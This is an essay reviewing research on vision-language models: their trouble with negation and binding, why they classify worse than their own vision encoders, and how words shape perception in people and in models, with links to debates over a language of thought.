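Negation is a simple test of whether a model handles logical operators, one of the six properties of a language-like format. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and four descriptions to choose from. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description described what was present, and 3% of the time when it described what was absent.

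Treating a caption as a bag of words explains why the score is 3%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Suppose the picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one is "This image does not include a dog". If "not" has almost no effect, the wrong answer matches the picture better because it mentions the dog.

Larger versions of CLIP did no better with negation, and neither did two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2. Their training captions contain few examples of it, since people rarely write down what a photograph does not show. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions.

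Alhamoud and colleagues generated millions of captions and multiple-choice questions containing negation. Training CLIP on these raised its accuracy on another set of photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%, while further training on ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7%, so the improvement evidently came from the new examples. The model still got nearly half the questions wrong. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports large improvements on two kinds of negation from retraining the early layers of the text encoder, with no loss in ordinary image search. *Not Just What's There* adds a separate component for negation and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged.

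An earlier attempt to improve how models handle negation shows that a model can learn to respond to "no" without learning how it changes a caption's meaning. ConCLIP, which was trained on negated captions built from a template, separated "a dog" from "no dog", but it gave almost the same embedding to every negated caption, regardless of the object. In a language of thought, NOT would combine with DOG or CAR without changing either concept.

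Models that generate answers in words have trouble with negation too. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance first fell and then rose with model size.

### What repairs have changed

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried to fix CLIP's insensitivity to word order. They trained it further, adding a wrong caption for each image by swapping words in the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, picked out the unscrambled caption 86% of the time, up from 46%, and scored 81% on relations, up from 63%, with little loss in ordinary classification.

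The results for individual relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP reached 99% on "wearing" and 100% on "eating", but stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". A model can reject a caption that says a shirt is wearing a man without using the image, but it needs the image to determine which of two objects is on the left. NegCLIP may therefore have learnt mainly which sentences are likely. Anudeep and Poddar cite evidence that methods which ignore the image rival CLIP on most tests of this kind. The training also did not carry over to negation. Before either model was trained on negated captions, NegCLIP scored 28.6% and CLIP scored 39.2%.

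Winoground, a set of 400 test items, makes this shortcut harder. Each item has two images and two captions that share the same words, with each caption correct for one image. Anudeep and Poddar tested five CLIP and SigLIP models on it. The models chose the right caption for both images in 28–37% of items, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also had to choose the right image for each caption, they passed only 7–12% of items.

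Some of the extra failures come from the way the test combines scores. Suppose image A scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with B's, while image B scores 0.26 with its own and 0.24 with A's. Each image scores higher with its own caption, but B's caption scores higher with image A than with image B, because A is closer to the words that the captions share. Anudeep and Poddar removed this shared part, and the stricter pass rate rose to 28–37%, the same as for matching images to captions. The correction requires both captions in advance, so it diagnoses the failure but doesn't improve the classifier. In the remaining failures, an image scored higher with the wrong caption.

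Newer encoders do much better with colours. On ColorSwap, where the captions swap the colours of objects, the largest SigLIP model matched both images correctly in 67% of items, compared with 36% for the small CLIP model.

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, examined what special training improves. They measured how accurately 15 models recognised an object, attribute or relation in a short caption, and how much of that accuracy they lost when the same item appeared in a longer one. CLIP scored 69.5% on the short captions and lost 2.3% of that accuracy on the long ones. CE-CLIP, another model trained with altered captions, scored 72.6% on the short captions but lost 3.7% of that on the long ones, even though its score on a standard test of composition had risen from 81% to 87%. It had become better at recognising the parts but worse at keeping track of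 them in a long caption. A different method, FSC-CLIP, reduced the loss. All the models still did worse as captions became more complex, mainly when there were more items of the same type. But the wrong captions in this study replaced one word with another, so a model that treats a caption as a bag of words could in principle pass. The study therefore measures how well models handle captions with many items, which is easier than keeping track of who did what to whom.

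Other 2026 papers look for fixes that don't use altered captions. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) warns that training with altered captions often makes a model worse at other tasks, and also trains CLIP to match images with short phrases such as "a red couch". In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) report gains on five benchmarks from training a model to reconstruct hidden parts of a caption from its image, and hidden parts of an image from its caption.

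### When a classifier would need grammar

A defender of structured representations can reply that ordinary classification seldom needs grammar. The category names in a benchmark almost never differ only in how the same words are arranged, so a system that ignores arrangement loses little accuracy. Its success therefore does not show that structure is useless for harder visual tasks. A safety inspector who searches for "construction sites with no barriers" needs a system that takes account of the "no", and someone looking for a red car beside a blue van needs one that matches each colour to the right vehicle.

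The reply is sound, and it also applies to some classification. A male American goldfinch in summer has a yellow body and a black cap, while a yellow-headed blackbird has a black body and a yellow head. The two descriptions contain nearly the same words, so a system identifying these birds from descriptions alone would need to know which colour belonged to which part.

Random-word experiments with CLIP cannot show how much a structured description would help in such a case. CLIP often fails to match colours to the parts of a bird, so it would gain little from a well-built sentence even if the sentence contained what a better system needed. Its failures are also in matching English captions to images, so the vision encoder could still have a structured format of its own. But if a classifier does nearly as well with gibberish after the name, its results don't support the idea that sentence-like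 structure makes it accurate.

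## Naming what is seen through a language model

Many vision-language models (VLMs) classify photographs less accurately than the vision encoders inside them, even though VLMs, unlike CLIP, can take in a question and a list of options and write an answer.

### From pixels to a name

Suppose a user gives a VLM a photograph of a goldfinch and asks which bird it shows. The vision encoder divides the image into small patches and produces a vector $v_j$ for each patch *j*. The language model can't use these vectors directly, because it works with the kind of vectors it has learnt for words. A connector converts them. In its simplest form, the connector is a single matrix $W$:

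$$h_j = W v_j$$

The language model receives the vectors $h_j$ and the question's vectors, and generates its answer one token at a time. The connector is often tiny compared with the parts it joins. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a connector with 50 million parameters links a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model.

A failure at any step can stop the system from naming a goldfinch. The encoder may not record the markings that distinguish the bird from a siskin. The connector may give the two birds nearly the same vectors, or it may give the goldfinch distinct vectors that the language model hasn't learnt to associate with the word "goldfinch". The language model may not have learnt the name at all. Or it may output "a small yellow bird", which is true but doesn't name the category.

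### Fifteen models and their encoders

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 VLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ImageNet and three sets of similar-looking categories: 102 flowers, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 101 dishes of food. Each photograph came with five possible names. For the flowers, pets and food, the four wrong names were those that an OpenCLIP model scored as most similar to the image. This kept the questions hard, and one CLIP model scored only 78.3% when choosing among five flower names, compared with 75.2% among all 102.

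Molmo, an open VLM, averaged 68.4% across the four datasets, while its vision encoder, a CLIP model, scored 86.7%. The best VLM, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, 4.6 points below its encoder. Skill at answering other questions about pictures did not predict these results. Two models that averaged about 48% on general tests differed by 19 points in classification.

However, the encoder's score also depends on language, because zero-shot classification uses CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder. The two encoders learnt to connect pictures with words from 400 million captioned images, whereas Molmo's captioning stage used fewer than a million. Some of the gap may reflect how much training each system had in linking images to names.

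To find out what would narrow the gap, Ghosh and colleagues trained their own VLMs, using the design of an earlier model called LLaVA-1.5, and changed one part at a time. They replaced its language model, Vicuna, with the stronger Qwen2, and its CLIP encoder with a better one called DFN-CLIP. In another experiment, they trained the language model as well as the connector during pretraining, the stage in which a VLM learns to caption images. Averaging their detailed results by dataset gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

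| Change | ImageNet | Flowers | Pets | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better language model | +5.1 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +12.5 | +7.5 |
| Better vision encoder, with pretraining | +3.8 | +5.4 | +3.6 | +5.1 | +4.5 |
| Language model also trained during pretraining | +3.6 | +6.4 | +7.9 | +4.3 | +5.5 |

The better language model raised scores on general questions about pictures about as much as it raised classification scores. The better encoder added 4.5 points to classification but only 1.2 to the general questions. Caption quality mattered surprisingly little. Human descriptions averaging 169 words did no better than web captions averaging fewer than ten.

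All the trained models gave their answers in the right format, so Ghosh and colleagues attribute the differences to "improved knowledge about the presented options". They did not test each language model's knowledge of the options without the pictures, but the results for individual datasets offer some support for their explanation. Qwen2 helped a great deal with pets and food but not at all with flowers, as one would expect if it had learned more than Vicuna about pets and food but no more about flowers. If it were simply better at using the encoder's output, it should have helped with flowers too. Training the language model on captioned images did help with flowers, perhaps because it linked their names to their appearance.

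Together, the changes raised accuracy from 52.8% to 73.4%, still well below Qwen2-VL's. Ghosh and colleagues think most of the remaining gap comes from pretraining, which used 1.4 trillion tokens for Qwen2-VL and a few hundred million for their model.

### Where the category goes missing

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for the step at which VLMs lose the category. They trained linear probes on the output of the vision encoder, the connector and the language model, and compared them with the answers that the models gave in words. Two versions of LLaVA gave these accuracies on dog breeds and bird species:

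| Model and test | Encoder | Connector | Language model's output | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, dogs | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, birds | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, dogs | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, birds | 90.0% | 85.0% | 22.5% | 18.0% |

These models lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy at the connector and 50 or more at the language model. The loss was small for broad categories: LLaVA-1.5's answers were right 93.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a probe on its encoder.

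A probe has an advantage over a model that answers in words, because it learns from labelled examples of the test categories. This advantage can't explain the whole drop, since the probe on the language model's output also had labelled examples and still did badly. But that probe used an average over the output tokens, so it may have missed information elsewhere in the model. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work in which researchers could match corresponding objects using image vectors inside a language model, even when the model's answer was wrong. The language model may therefore retain visual details without using them in its answer.

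Answers that don't match the listed class names seem to be a minor cause of classification errors. A model that recognises a goldfinch but writes "finch" gets no credit, so *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (2026) forced small VLMs to produce only names from the list. Accuracy rose only marginally. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data instead. Only 0.17% of the examples used to teach LLaVA to answer questions about images were about dog breeds.

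### Telling things apart and knowing their names

A system can distinguish two kinds of aircraft without being able to name either. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, using linear probes for distinguishing and questions for naming. On a set of remote-sensing images, a probe on Qwen3-VL's visual features reached 96.0% accuracy. The model itself correctly answered 71.3% of multiple-choice questions and 62.9% of true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%. Further training on images from specialised fields improved the answers substantially, which suggests that the model had lacked the link between its visual features and the right terms.

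On ordinary photographs of aircraft, the model's multiple-choice answers were more accurate than the probe (92.3% against 55.7%). The multiple-choice test is easier, because each question offers only some of the dataset's categories, while the probe has to choose among all of them. This makes the result for ordinary aircraft hard to interpret, but it strengthens the result for remote sensing, where the model did worse on the easier test.

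Yu and colleagues also tested models that can both analyse and produce images. A probe on one of them, Bagel, identified 82.4% of real bird photographs. When Bagel drew birds from species names, the probe identified only 36.6% of the drawings. Differences between drawings and photographs may explain part of the drop, but some of the drawings also lacked the species' defining features.

Being able to describe a thing in words doesn't guarantee recognising it either. For *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 3,216 images of 1,090 culturally specific things, such as dishes, festivals and the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. Given only the names, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced an acceptable short description for 90.5% of them. When it was given pictures and asked for the names, it scored 44.6%.

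Producing a rare name is harder than saying something true about a thing whose name is given, so the two tasks aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison would ask for the name from a written description. But the mismatch persisted when the researchers asked for facts both times. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on factual questions that named the thing and 40.2% when a picture replaced the name.

The researchers then altered models to correct individual recognition errors. Most methods corrected nearly all of them, but the altered models still scored only 8–28% on factual questions about the things in the pictures. A model can evidently learn to output "nadaswaram" for a particular photograph without connecting the photograph to its stored information about nadaswarams.

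Multiple-choice tests hide much of this difficulty. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models, which gave an organism's correct common name 3.9% of the time on average but scored 64.5% on the same images when given four names to choose from. The paper concludes that the models had the knowledge but could not retrieve it. This is only partly convincing, because the wrong names were chosen at random from the same broad class, so a model could often rule out a penguin or an ostrich without knowing the right answer. The models did better with scientific names (12.3%) than with common ones, perhaps because common names vary more. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), small models sometimes confidently named species that don't exist.

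A model that can't connect a word with part of an image can fail even at a task that doesn't require naming. In *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name*, Su and Kreshuk (2026) showed models two drawings of ants and asked which had the larger legs, antennae or mandibles (jaws), or whether they were the same size. Qwen3.8, an open model released in August 2026, scored 90.5% for legs but only 38.6% for mandibles, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Colouring the mandibles green and calling them "object" raised its score to 81.4%, so the model could compare them when it didn't have to find them by name. In a separate test, it identified green mandibles correctly only 0.4% of the time.

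### Have newer models closed the gap?

For everyday categories, the gap has narrowed, and part of it came from errors in the test labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the test photographs for 625 of ImageNet's categories. Among the images that could be given a valid label, they found that about a tenth had originally been labelled wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, choosing from all 1,000 category names, scored 76.4% with the old labels and 82.4% with the new ones. The contrastive model SigLIP 2 rose from 84.1% to 87.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.7 points to 4.7. The best classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels stayed at 90%.

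The choice of options made a much larger difference. On a smaller sample with the old labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the wrong options were three random names, 90.7% when they were three names that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when they were all 999 other names. GPT-4V's 90.1% in the Princeton experiment, which used 86 categories, therefore doesn't show that it could match a good vision encoder on a longer list.

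Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) still have trouble with specialised images. Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, tested Google's Gemma 4 on crops, weeds, pests and plant diseases. Probes on its vision encoder did about as well as probes on DINOv3, a recent self-supervised model, with scores of 0.60 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 4's written answers were right only 19–40% of the time. The researchers warn that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the probes had labelled examples and a fixed list of categories, and the two tests were scored differently.

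They also tried to help Gemma 4 by giving it a checklist of the features an expert would examine. When the model worked through the checklist before answering, its accuracy fell from 29.7% to 23.0% on diseases and from 18.5% to 11.1% on pests. Putting observations into words evidently doesn't help a model that can't connect them to the right diagnosis.

Proprietary models may perform better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 79.7% on the mandibles in Su and Kreshuk's basic test, without green colouring. *MarrBench* (2026) tested still newer systems on a range of classic vision tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 65.2 out of 100. The systems were better at recognising what was in an image than at tracing exact shapes. But these tasks don't measure how well a system names similar categories, and outside researchers cannot probe encoders that companies keep private. It is therefore unknown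 whether the strongest current models still perform worse than their own encoders.

### What a stronger language model adds

The language model can be the part most worth improving even when it loses visual detail. Chandhok and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-NeXT whose language models had 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Accuracy on dog breeds was 31.0% with the smaller language model and 49.4% with the larger one. A probe on the encoder scored about 91% in both versions, so the larger model gained by making better use of much the same visual information.

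The gain has limits, since adding parameters seems to improve what a model can say about things more than its ability to recognise them. Rayeed and colleagues found that enlarging InternVL3 from 8 to 38 billion parameters added 18.7 points for identifying an organism's broad class, such as birds or insects, but only 6.5 points for scientific names. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests, a larger version of Qwen3-VL described 21 percentage points more of the cultural items than a small one, but its recognition score was less than two points higher.

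Those tests also give some evidence on whether knowing about the options helps. Models' recognition rates were 12 to 27 points higher for things they could describe than for things they couldn't. The researchers emphasise that the correlation was weak, but for GPT-5.2 this is partly because the model could describe nearly everything, which leaves few failures to compare. A difference of that size fits Ghosh and colleagues' explanation that the language model contributes facts learnt from text. A model could store such facts in any format. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since a famous instrument is likely to appear in more books and more captioned photographs.

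## How words change perception in people and in models

A VLM that names a goldfinch turns an image into words. Words can also change how a person or a model processes an image. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, and researchers now look for similar effects inside VLMs.

### Two Russian blues

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to call lighter blues *goluboy* and darker ones *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, gave Russian and English speakers a timed test with shades of both kinds. The Russian speakers told two shades apart faster when one was goluboy and the other siniy than when both had the same name, but the English speakers had no such advantage.

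Years of using two words for blue might have permanently changed how Russian speakers see the colour, or the words might come to mind during the test and help only then. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* explains that giving people a second task during the test can help decide between these possibilities. A verbal task makes the colour words harder to use, but it should not undo a permanent change in vision. According to Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See*, the Russian speakers lost their advantage when the second task was verbal but kept it when it was spatial. The words therefore seem to have helped during the test. They may have changed what people saw, or only how quickly people decided.

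Researchers dispute how far the finding extends. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the tasks with Russian and English speakers and argued that language has only a limited influence. Another well-known claim was that colour names have more effect on the right side of the visual field, which projects to the hemisphere that usually handles language. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes several failures to reproduce this. In one, 230 people took part in ten versions of the original experiments, and category effects appeared equally on both sides.

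*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026) compares "Russian" and "English" versions of a network designed to resemble parts of the brain. Different blues produced more distinct patterns of activity in the Russian version, which learned two words for blue, than in the English one (an average dissimilarity of 11.93 against 7.92). For greens, the dissimilarity was almost the same in both versions (7.08 and 7.05). The simulation shows that learning two words for blue could make the patterns more distinct, but not that this happens in people.

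### Leebish and grecious aliens

In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested whether names help people learn categories even when the names add no information. Participants imagined exploring a planet and learned which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid. One kind had a flatter base and a slight ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. After each choice, a bell or a buzz indicated whether the participant was right. Some participants then read or heard a nonsense name, "leebish" or "grecious". The bell or buzz had already revealed the alien's category, but people who received names still learned faster. In another group, each alien moved up or down to show where it "lived", which was just as informative as a name but did not help in the same way.

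Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, repeated one of these experiments online and did not find that people learned faster with names. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, reports that the replication had 76 participants, one more than the original. Those who heard the names scored about 9 percentage points higher than those who read them, but the two groups with names, taken together, did not differ reliably from the two without.

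That analysis treats the nine scores from each participant as if they came from nine different people, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are and makes differences in the speed of learning harder to detect. The participants also varied much more in age (22 to 78) than the students in the original study. The original effect may be real, but it now needs a larger test.

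Names may make some categories easier to learn and others harder. Hofer's *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a model in which a name leads people to expect a certain kind of category, so they learn faster if the category is of that kind and more slowly if it isn't.

Putting things into words can also make people worse at recognising them. In a classic experiment, people who described a face they had seen in a video were later less able to pick it out of a line-up. When 22 laboratories repeated this with a 20-minute delay before the description, correct identifications fell by 16 percentage points. When 31 laboratories asked for the description straight after the video, the drop was 4 points. A description leaves out the many details of a face that words can't express.

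### Sorting pictures without language

Lupyan and others have suggested that language matters most for categories based on a single feature. A canary, a lemon and a yellow hat have little in common except their colour, so grouping them means ignoring nearly everything else about them. Silently holding on to the word "yellow" might help. Animals share many features, so people should need less help from a word to group them. On this view, people who have lost much of their language should have particular trouble grouping yellow things.

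*The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (Benn, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested this in people with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke. In the first study, 11 people with aphasia looked at grids of 20 pictures and picked out those that belonged to a category. They were 95% accurate with both kinds of category, close to the 97% of healthy participants.

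A second study tested five people with aphasia, none of whom could name more than 11 of the 60 drawings on a standard test. They judged pictures one at a time and averaged 90% for many-feature categories and 87% for single-feature ones, compared with about 98% for healthy participants. The extra difficulty with single features fits the hypothesis. But the person who named only one drawing scored 96% and 95%, and another who named four scored 96% and 91%. Neither differed significantly from the people without aphasia, so being able to produce names can't be necessary for this task.

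Benn and colleagues then scanned 14 healthy adults. They located each person's language network, the brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and measured its activity while the person sorted pictures. The language network responded about as weakly to sorting as to made-up words, and equally for both kinds of category. A different network, which responds to many kinds of demanding task, was active during sorting, and more so for single-feature categories. Parts of the two networks lie next to each other, so a stroke can easily damage both. That may be why some people with aphasia find single-feature categories hard.

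Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, report the same pattern in tasks other than categorisation. The brain's language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, follow a computer program or listen to music, and some people with severe aphasia can still play chess and reason about causes. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that language mechanisms do not support non-linguistic thinking.

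All these people had learnt language before they were tested, and they were sorting things into categories they already knew, so language may have helped them acquire those categories. But pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that contain a person from those that don't, and can then do the same with new photographs. At least some visual categories can therefore be learnt without any public language.

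### Does a separate language network settle it?

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, accept that the brain handles language in specialised areas but deny that the rest of thinking is independent of language. They argue that skills such as processing grammar become specialised and separate as people become fluent, but that language may still have shaped other abilities. They compare this to language models, which develop dedicated circuits for matching nouns with verbs. Those circuits may have little to do with how a model diagnoses a patient, but the model still learned to diagnose patients from text.

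Their positive case is that a vocabulary contains thousands of useful abstractions that no individual could have invented alone. Their main example is number words, because people without them struggle to track exact quantities. They also cite evidence that deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's minds. In vision experiments, hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them.

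This reply answers the evidence from brain scans of adults, which cannot show how an ability developed. It answers less well the evidence from the two people who sorted pictures normally after losing nearly all their words, because Lupyan and colleagues also think that language helps during a task. They cite an older study in which people with aphasia had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Benn and colleagues tested the same kind of judgement and found that the problem was inconsistent. The evidence from deaf children is hard to interpret because a child without a shared language also misses much of the conversation and teaching that other children get.

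The disagreement is smaller for visual categories than for abstract thought. Lupyan and colleagues expect non-linguistic experience to be enough for the kinds of intelligence other animals have, which would include a pigeon's ability to recognise people. They predict that AI systems trained without language would struggle with more distinctively human abilities, such as analogy. If they are right, studying image classifiers is unlikely to reveal the main benefits of language.

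### Comparing models with the visual brain

Another approach is to compare how well different artificial networks match activity in the human visual system. Several studies have found that CLIP, which learnt from captioned images, matches higher visual areas better than earlier vision models do. This might mean that language shapes human vision too, but CLIP's larger set of training images could also explain the closer match.

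*Language modulates vision* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing different brains as well as different models. It focuses on a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects. CLIP's advantage there was greater on the left, the side where most people process language. In 33 stroke patients, the more damage there was to the fibres connecting this region with a language area, the worse CLIP matched the region's activity and the better MoCo, a self-supervised model, matched it.

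The models were the same for every patient, so differences in their training cannot explain why the match varied between patients. General damage to vision is also a poor explanation, because it should have made both models fit worse. This is the best evidence here that language areas influence the visual brain, but it is a correlation in a small group, and strokes rarely damage only one connection. The result shows that CLIP's advantage shrinks with damage but does not show that it disappears.

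In *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025) used recordings of electrical brain activity from ten people who viewed 16,740 pictures. They tried to predict this activity from a vision network's embeddings of the pictures and a language model's embeddings of written descriptions. The vision network's predictions were best about 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the language model's were best at about 365 milliseconds. Combining the two kinds of embeddings worked better than using either alone. Nouns and adjectives from the descriptions improved on the vision network's predictions, but verbs did not.

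These results do not show that the brain was using words at 365 milliseconds. People may silently name what they see by then, but they may also just have recognised what the object is and what it is for. A description contains that information, and a language model can encode it. GPT-4V also generated the descriptions from the pictures, so the "language" side of the comparison included information from a vision system.

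### How a question changes the image inside a model

Researchers can intervene in a VLM far more precisely than in a brain. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) asked whether a question changes the vectors that represent an image or only determines which of them the model uses. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, and put the question before the image. The order matters because each position in such a model can draw only on earlier ones, so if the image comes first, its vectors cannot reflect the question.

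The test images showed three coloured shapes. For a question such as "How many green shapes are there?", the researchers trained linear probes to predict from a shape's vectors whether the question was about that shape. The probes did no better than guessing in the early layers but were accurate in the middle and late ones. They did no better than guessing in any layer when the researchers replaced the question with a general description or gave the model no text. The vectors evidently encode which shapes matter for the question.

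A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Song and colleagues also tested whether the mark affects the answer. They compared the vectors for the same object when the question was about it ($h_i^{\text{asked}}$) and when it was not ($h_i^{\text{other}}$), and averaged the difference over *n* examples:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{asked}} - h_i^{\text{other}}\right)$$

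They then scaled *r* and added it to the vectors of a different object. In an image with one green shape and a blue cross, for example, adding *r* to the cross's vectors can change the model's count of green shapes from 1 to 2. This changed the answer to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all questions about whether a shape was present or where it was. Random vectors of the same length were less effective. A mark taken from one type of question mostly worked for the others, and marks taken from simple drawings also worked on photographs.

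Song and colleagues also found that, in later layers, the instruction to focus on shape strengthened the part of each object's vectors that encoded its shape, and the instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour. When the model was asked what was to the left of a blue square, the vectors for the object on the left represented that object's colour and shape more strongly. To test whether such changes affect the model's answers, the researchers froze that object's vectors partway through the model. The model's margin in favour of the correct colour or shape then shrank.

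Freezing the vectors stops every later change to them, so this test alone cannot show that the strengthening was responsible. The experiments also used mostly artificial images, and did not test whether putting a question first helps a model tell a goldfinch from a siskin. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting text first brought modest improvements on three perceptual tasks. Their own results show that words can change how a VLM represents an image, and that its answers depend on at least some of those changes. The results are weaker evidence that putting text first improves performance.

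### When the picture and the sentence disagree

Text can also influence a VLM's answer when it conflicts with the image. When two senses disagree, people tend to rely more on whichever is more reliable at the time. If an object is hard to see, for example, they give more weight to how it feels. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar tested whether six open VLMs follow the same rule.

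Each model had to estimate the position of a red marker on a line that ran from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker with varying amounts of blur and noise. A sentence also gave the position, either exactly or as a range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". In the critical trials the two sources differed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers first measured each model's errors with the image alone and with the text alone. If $\sigma_v^2$ is the average squared error with the image and $\sigma_t^2$ the average squared error with the text, the best weight for the image is

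$$w = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

and the text gets the remaining weight, $1 - w$. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.05 with the image and 0.10 with the text. The squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.01, so *w* is 0.01/0.0125, or 0.8. If the image indicates 0.60 and the text 0.50, the best estimate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58. If blur raises the typical error with the image to 0.20, *w* falls to 0.2 and the best estimate moves to 0.52.

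This formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve. A range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6" instead rules out every value outside it, so the researchers also calculated the best weights on that basis. All six models increased the image's weight when they should have, but by too little. When the best weight rose by 0.6, Qwen3-VL-32B came closest, increasing its weight by about 0.49, while Phi-4-multimodal increased its weight by only 0.07.

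Even an average weight of 0.3 for the image may overstate how carefully the models combined it with the text. Between 39% and 78% of their answers repeated the midpoint of the range in the text, so a model could reach that average by copying the text most of the time and reading the image the rest of the time, without combining them. When the researchers removed the scale from the line, which made the image harder to read, five of the models almost ignored the image.

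In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for instance, and asked models about the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". On clear images, the models reported the colour shown 64–79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09. Naming things with no typical colour, such as cars and cups, did not have this effect. As the researchers removed more colour from the photographs, the noun's influence grew relative to the image's in five of the six models.

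Xie and Alanwar cite work in which models encoded the image correctly but went wrong later, when the visual information was combined with prior expectations. If the same happens when the word "banana" leads a model to answer "yellow", the word changes the answer more than the perception. This resembles the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. They can see the green ink, but the written word interferes with their answer. Competition from text may likewise contribute to the loss of visual detail between a VLM's encoder and its answer, though there may be other causes.

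### Why none of this decides about mentalese

Words can affect perception without a language of thought. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a question adds something to an image's vectors and strengthens other parts of them. Both are simple arithmetic on lists of numbers and don't require the image to be represented in a sentence-like format. The word "yellow" might help a person in much the same way, by strengthening the brain's response to colour.

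Such effects don't count against mentalese either. Fodor could say that a listener translates "yellow" into a mentalese symbol, which then directs attention to colour. The verbal task in the Russian experiment interfered with a public language, and his theory doesn't imply that it would also disrupt mentalese. If words do change what people see, that is a greater problem for another of Fodor's views, that perception is largely insulated from the rest of what a person knows.

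Evidence that people and animals can sort pictures without language is just as inconclusive. Fodor thought that infants and animals have mentalese, so he would expect pigeons and people with severe aphasia to form categories, but so would someone who thinks that vision uses only picture-like representations. Low activity in the brain's language network suggests that a person isn't using English, but a scan of brain activity cannot show the format of the information in a region. Object files are supposed to work without English even if they are sentence-like.

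Lupyan and colleagues argue that language shapes perception and thought, but they also say this does not imply "that the medium of thinking or perceiving is linguistic". Their theory could be true whether or not the mind has mentalese.

The mark that Song and colleagues found is more relevant to format than any of the label effects, because they identified it inside the model and showed what it does. The same mark can attach to a cross, a heart or a photographed wine glass, much as different items can fill one role. This is only weak evidence of role-filler independence, because a highlighter pen can also mark any word on a page without affecting how the words combine.

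## Symbol-like binding inside vision-language models

The mark that Song and colleagues found in a VLM shows which object a question is about. To describe a scene, a model also has to record which colour belongs to which shape. Adding up its vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" would lose this information, because the total is the same whichever shape is red. Psychologists call the difficulty of keeping track of which features go together the binding problem.

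### Mistakes in crowded scenes

A model could avoid the problem by using a separate code for every combination of features, so that its codes for a red square and a red circle had nothing in common. But it would then have to learn each combination separately. Reusing one code for "red" lets a model represent combinations that were not in its training data, at the risk of mixing up objects that share features.

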